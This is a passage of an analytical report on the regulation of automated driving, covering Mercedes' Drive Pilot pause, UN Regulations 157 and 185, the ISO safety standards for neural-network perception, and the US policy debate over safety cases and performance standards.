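Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the facelifted S-Class it presented in January 2026. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) calls this a pause, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose the system later that year.

The restrictions had made Drive Pilot hard to sell. Even the fastest version worked only up to 95 km/h, and too few customers found that attractive, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. InsideEVs reports that the system was also very expensive to build, and that American customers paid $2,500 a year for it. Mercedes-Benz itself cited the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the US. The company intends to return to Levels 3 and 4 but has given no date.

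Drive Pilot's replacement is MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the Level 2 system with two parallel software stacks. It also drives in cities, so it faces far more varied situations than Drive Pilot did, but the driver is responsible throughout. Mercedes-Benz can therefore offer a more capable system with a weaker safety claim. The company again relies on the driver to brake for a stopped car that the software misses, although the Ford crashes show how unreliable drivers can be.

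### Regulation 157 in figures

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which in practice means Level 3 driving on motorways. Countries adopted it in 2020 with a limit of 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars and allowed approved systems to change lanes on their own. These are its main requirements for following and stopping:

| Situation | Requirement |
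|---|---|
| Following at up to 60 km/h | A time gap that rises from 1.0 s at 7 km/h to 1.6 s (27 m) at 60 km/h |
| Following above 60 km/h | The minimum distance under national traffic law |
| Vehicle ahead brakes fully | No collision, provided the car had kept its minimum distance |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | A full stop behind it, from any speed at which the system operates |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Permitted only for an imminent collision. Any braking above 5 m/s² counts as one |
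| Driver ignores a takeover request | A minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 s after the request unless there is a severe fault |
| Braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre | Generally no more than 4 m/s² |

At 95 km/h, a car covers 264 m in the 10 seconds after a takeover request and another 87 m while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore be able to drive at least 350 m without the driver's help, and to brake for anything in its way. Under the original version of the regulation, the car made this stop in its own lane. A car that can change lanes by itself could in principle reach the shoulder, if there is room in the traffic.

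For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation has a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes up 8.3 m of that gap, and a delay of 0.35 seconds takes up the other 3.5 m. The calculation is the same as in Teuber and colleagues' invariant for ACC, with a response delay added. If another vehicle cuts in closer than the limit, the automated vehicle may hit it without breaking the rule.

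Given the crashes described earlier, the requirement about stationary vehicles is the strictest. Ford's ACC did not respond to a stationary vehicle at 62 mph or more, and an automated lane-keeping system with such a cut-off could not get approval for higher speeds. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 36 m to stop from 60 km/h, 83 m from 95 km/h and 148 m from 130 km/h. The distance at which the car must detect a stationary vehicle therefore roughly quadruples between the old limit of 60 km/h and the new one of 130 km/h, which helps explain why Mercedes-Benz did not simply raise Drive Pilot's top speed to 130 km/h.

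### One missed car, three standards

Regulation 157 specifies what the car must do but not how engineers should ensure that it does. For that, they use voluntary ISO standards. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car, which the camera network misses.

**ISO 26262** applies if the cause is a fault, such as a loose connector that freezes the image or a damaged memory cell that corrupts some of the network's numbers. The hazard would rate badly for severity because people could die, for frequency because stopped traffic is common on busy motorways, and for controllability because a driver who is reading cannot brake in time. It would probably be assigned level D, the strictest of four, which has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Developers respond with memory checks, spare sensors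 and a backup computer. They have to show that the network runs exactly as trained, but the standard does not require them to show that it was trained well.

**ISO 21448** applies when all the hardware and code work but the network still misses an obstacle in the lane. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, an unlit car at night or an overturned lorry showing only its underside. They then improve the system, add a sensor that does not share the weakness, or shrink the operational design domain, as with Drive Pilot's restriction to fair weather. Mercedes-Benz applied an early version of this standard alongside ISO 26262. The company describes comparing radar data with stereo camera and lidar data so that the car does not brake for bridges or manhole covers. The software must also brake when lidar detects an obstacle that the camera network misses.

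The standard also requires a search for dangerous conditions that nobody has listed, which takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one stopped car in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and these must resemble the encounters customers will have.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers the neural network itself. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers translate the vehicle's safety goal into requirements for the network, such as detecting stationary vehicles at 83 m in all permitted light conditions with a stated miss rate. They specify which images the training and test data must contain, check the labels, and keep the test data separate. If the network misses a stopped car in a test, they must determine whether the data contained too few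 such vehicles, the labels were wrong, or the network's design was unsuitable. They also plan how to monitor the network after release and combine the evidence into a safety argument, much as SMIRK's developers did with AMLAS.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for far more evidence about the network than ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 does. Neither it nor ISO 21448 sets an acceptable miss rate, so the developer has to choose one and justify it. The choice matters because the network is likely to account for most of the risk. If a car meets a stopped vehicle once every 10 hours and its network misses one in 10,000, a miss occurs every 100,000 hours. With these invented figures, misses are 1,000 times as frequent as the hardware failures that ISO 26262 tolerates at level D. Other sensors would then have to detect nearly all the vehicles the network misses.

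Drive Pilot's design predates ISO/PAS 8800 by several years, so its original approval cannot have relied on that specification.

### The new UN regulation

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for rules on all kinds of automated driving systems, from Level 3 motorway pilots to robotaxis. It adopted the same technical content under two treaties because countries belong to different ones. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether and how to apply it.

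Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Failure is unlikely, since the vote was unanimous among the members present. Officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, although UN News (2026) expected this within about a month of the vote.

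The new rules do not apply to driver assistance systems such as openpilot, BlueCruise, Tesla's supervised system and the replacement for Drive Pilot.

The safety case is central to the UN rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and report serious events after launch. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case and may order its own tests.

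The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft also contained rules of behaviour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". Other provisions concern reactions to emergency vehicles and unreasonable disruption of traffic, the two main complaints about Waymo's cars.

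### What the fallback has to achieve

The fallback rules distinguish systems that may call on a human in the car from those that may not. Drive Pilot would belong to the first group and a robotaxi to the second. If the human does not respond or there is none, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated* risk condition. The new term avoids the implication, which Koopman criticised after the Cruise crash, that any such stop carries the lowest possible risk.

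Manufacturers must describe how the system responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundant parts, different kinds of backup or switching functions off, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The rules are less clear about where the car should end up. In April 2026 the standards body SAE proposed guidance that would require both kinds of system to aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). SAE also noted that a manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs). Under such a rule, many of the stops during the San Francisco power cut could have gone unreported.

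Under the draft, a car must stay stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's robotaxi would have broken this rule when it pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The Alliance objects that emergency crews may take a long time to arrive in parts of the US. That is a fair objection for a car stopped in a fast lane after a minor collision, but letting a remote operator release the car would address it better than letting the car decide alone.

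### Tests, audits and arguments

An authority can base its approval on set tests, an audit of the developer's process, or a judgement of the developer's argument. Each gives it a different view of the network:

| Basis of approval | What the assessor examines | Evidence about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Set tests | The complete car on a track or road | Whether the car stopped for the test targets |
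| Process audit | The company's procedures and records | How the company collects data, trains networks and approves updates |
| Safety case | Claims and evidence for one system | Whatever the claims depend on, possibly including miss rates for each kind of vehicle and light |

Fixed tests are independent and hard to dispute. They need no access to the network, so a manufacturer can keep its design secret. But they cover few situations, and a few passes prove little, as with SMIRK's simulated drives. A developer can also train the network on the same targets that the test uses.

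An audit suits products that change often, because the assessor approves the company's procedures and need not repeat the whole assessment after each update. It can require practices such as keeping test images separate from training images. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a network that misses unlit lorries, and the auditor may never see a detection result. A proposal to the UN working groups would extend this approach with an AI management system that covers data, model development and verification (GlobalAutoRegs). It would regulate how the organisation manages AI rather than set technical requirements for the network.

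A safety case can contain the most evidence about the network, but the manufacturer chooses what to claim. It might claim a miss rate for the camera network, or only that camera, radar and lidar together rarely miss anything, which would not reveal the network's own weaknesses. The reviewer then needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. SMIRK's safety case shows why this is hard, because it seemed to meet every requirement until one compared the individual figures.

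Regulation 157 combines fixed limits and track tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The new regulation relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative at a UN session in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026)). The European Union's own rules on fully automated vehicles combine methods on the grounds that such systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. This argument is convincing for a robotaxi, which meets too many situations for any list of tests to cover. It is less convincing as a reason to omit numerical limits where they can be set, as they can for stopping behind a stationary car.

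The new regulation is less specific than Regulation 157 about the comparison with a human driver. Regulation 157 includes a model of a competent driver for cut-ins on motorways. This driver needs 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds. An assessor can simulate a cut-in and check whether this driver would have avoided the crash. The new regulation extends the comparison to all driving but has no such model. Proposed guidance treats the comparison as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it and does not presume any method to be better than another (GlobalAutoRegs). Two manufacturers could therefore both comply while holding their networks to very different standards.

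### Industry and its critics

The Alliance, which represents carmakers, and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, both told NHTSA that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria. They disagree about who should judge a system before it goes on sale.

The Alliance supported the adoption of the global rules and accepts safety cases in principle, but opposes making them a condition for release in the US. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth the rules call for, and that waiting for approval would delay technology that could save lives. It also considers some duties open-ended because the text does not specify how many test scenarios are enough. It believes the ban on causing collisions is unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other drivers are unpredictable. It wants companies to be allowed to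 choose independent reviewers from their own staff, and worries that detailed safety documents could reveal trade secrets or be used as evidence in lawsuits. It recommends that NHTSA audit documents and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after launch.

Consumer Reports fears that, without an outside check, safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants independent experts to verify them and companies to report the miles driven with automation engaged. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects other road users as well as a human does, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Such a test would examine the ability that failed in the Ford crashes. Of all the proposals here, it comes closest to requiring direct evidence about perception from every manufacturer.

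The Alliance is right that a reviewer without expertise adds little, but that is also a reason to build expertise. Enforcement after launch has been slow. NHTSA took more than four years to close its case on Tesla's false braking, and it investigated Ford's system for missing stopped cars only after people had died. A reviewer who asks for miss rates by vehicle type might find a network's systematic blind spot before it causes crashes, which an authority that waits for crash reports cannot do. The objection to the collision rule is stronger, because no evidence could prove compliance with an absolute ban, whereas assessors could check compliance with a stated limit on risk.

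### Planned performance standards in the US

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle does not meet a federal standard or has a safety defect. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

Many existing standards assume that a human sits behind a steering wheel, so a car without a steering wheel may be unable to show that it complies. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) asked for comments on a project that examined 81 standards for such obstacles. Adapting the standards would remove barriers for vehicles without manual controls, but would not test how well a neural network perceives the road.

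The other problem is how to regulate the driving itself. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft UN rules, including whether their requirements were feasible and whether they conflicted with American standards. The US voted for the regulation in June. Under the treaty, the US should now start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot. In July, Jonathan Morrison confirmed in a letter to robotaxi developers that the agency had begun to develop federal performance standards.

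These standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle passes. A safety case does not fit this form well, and the Alliance suggests putting it in a separate regulation on documentation. A standard in the usual form would look more like the emergency-braking rule, which specifies speeds, targets and light conditions. The Alliance cites NHTSA's January 2025 statement that the data, methods and metrics for standards on automated driving "do not yet exist".

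If NHTSA follows both paths, a manufacturer would have to pass fixed tests and also document why the network can be trusted in situations the tests don't cover. Consumer Reports insists on both, and says that submitting a safety case should never exempt a vehicle from the federal standards. Meanwhile, drafts of the first amendments to the UN rules are due by January 2028, and final proposals by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).
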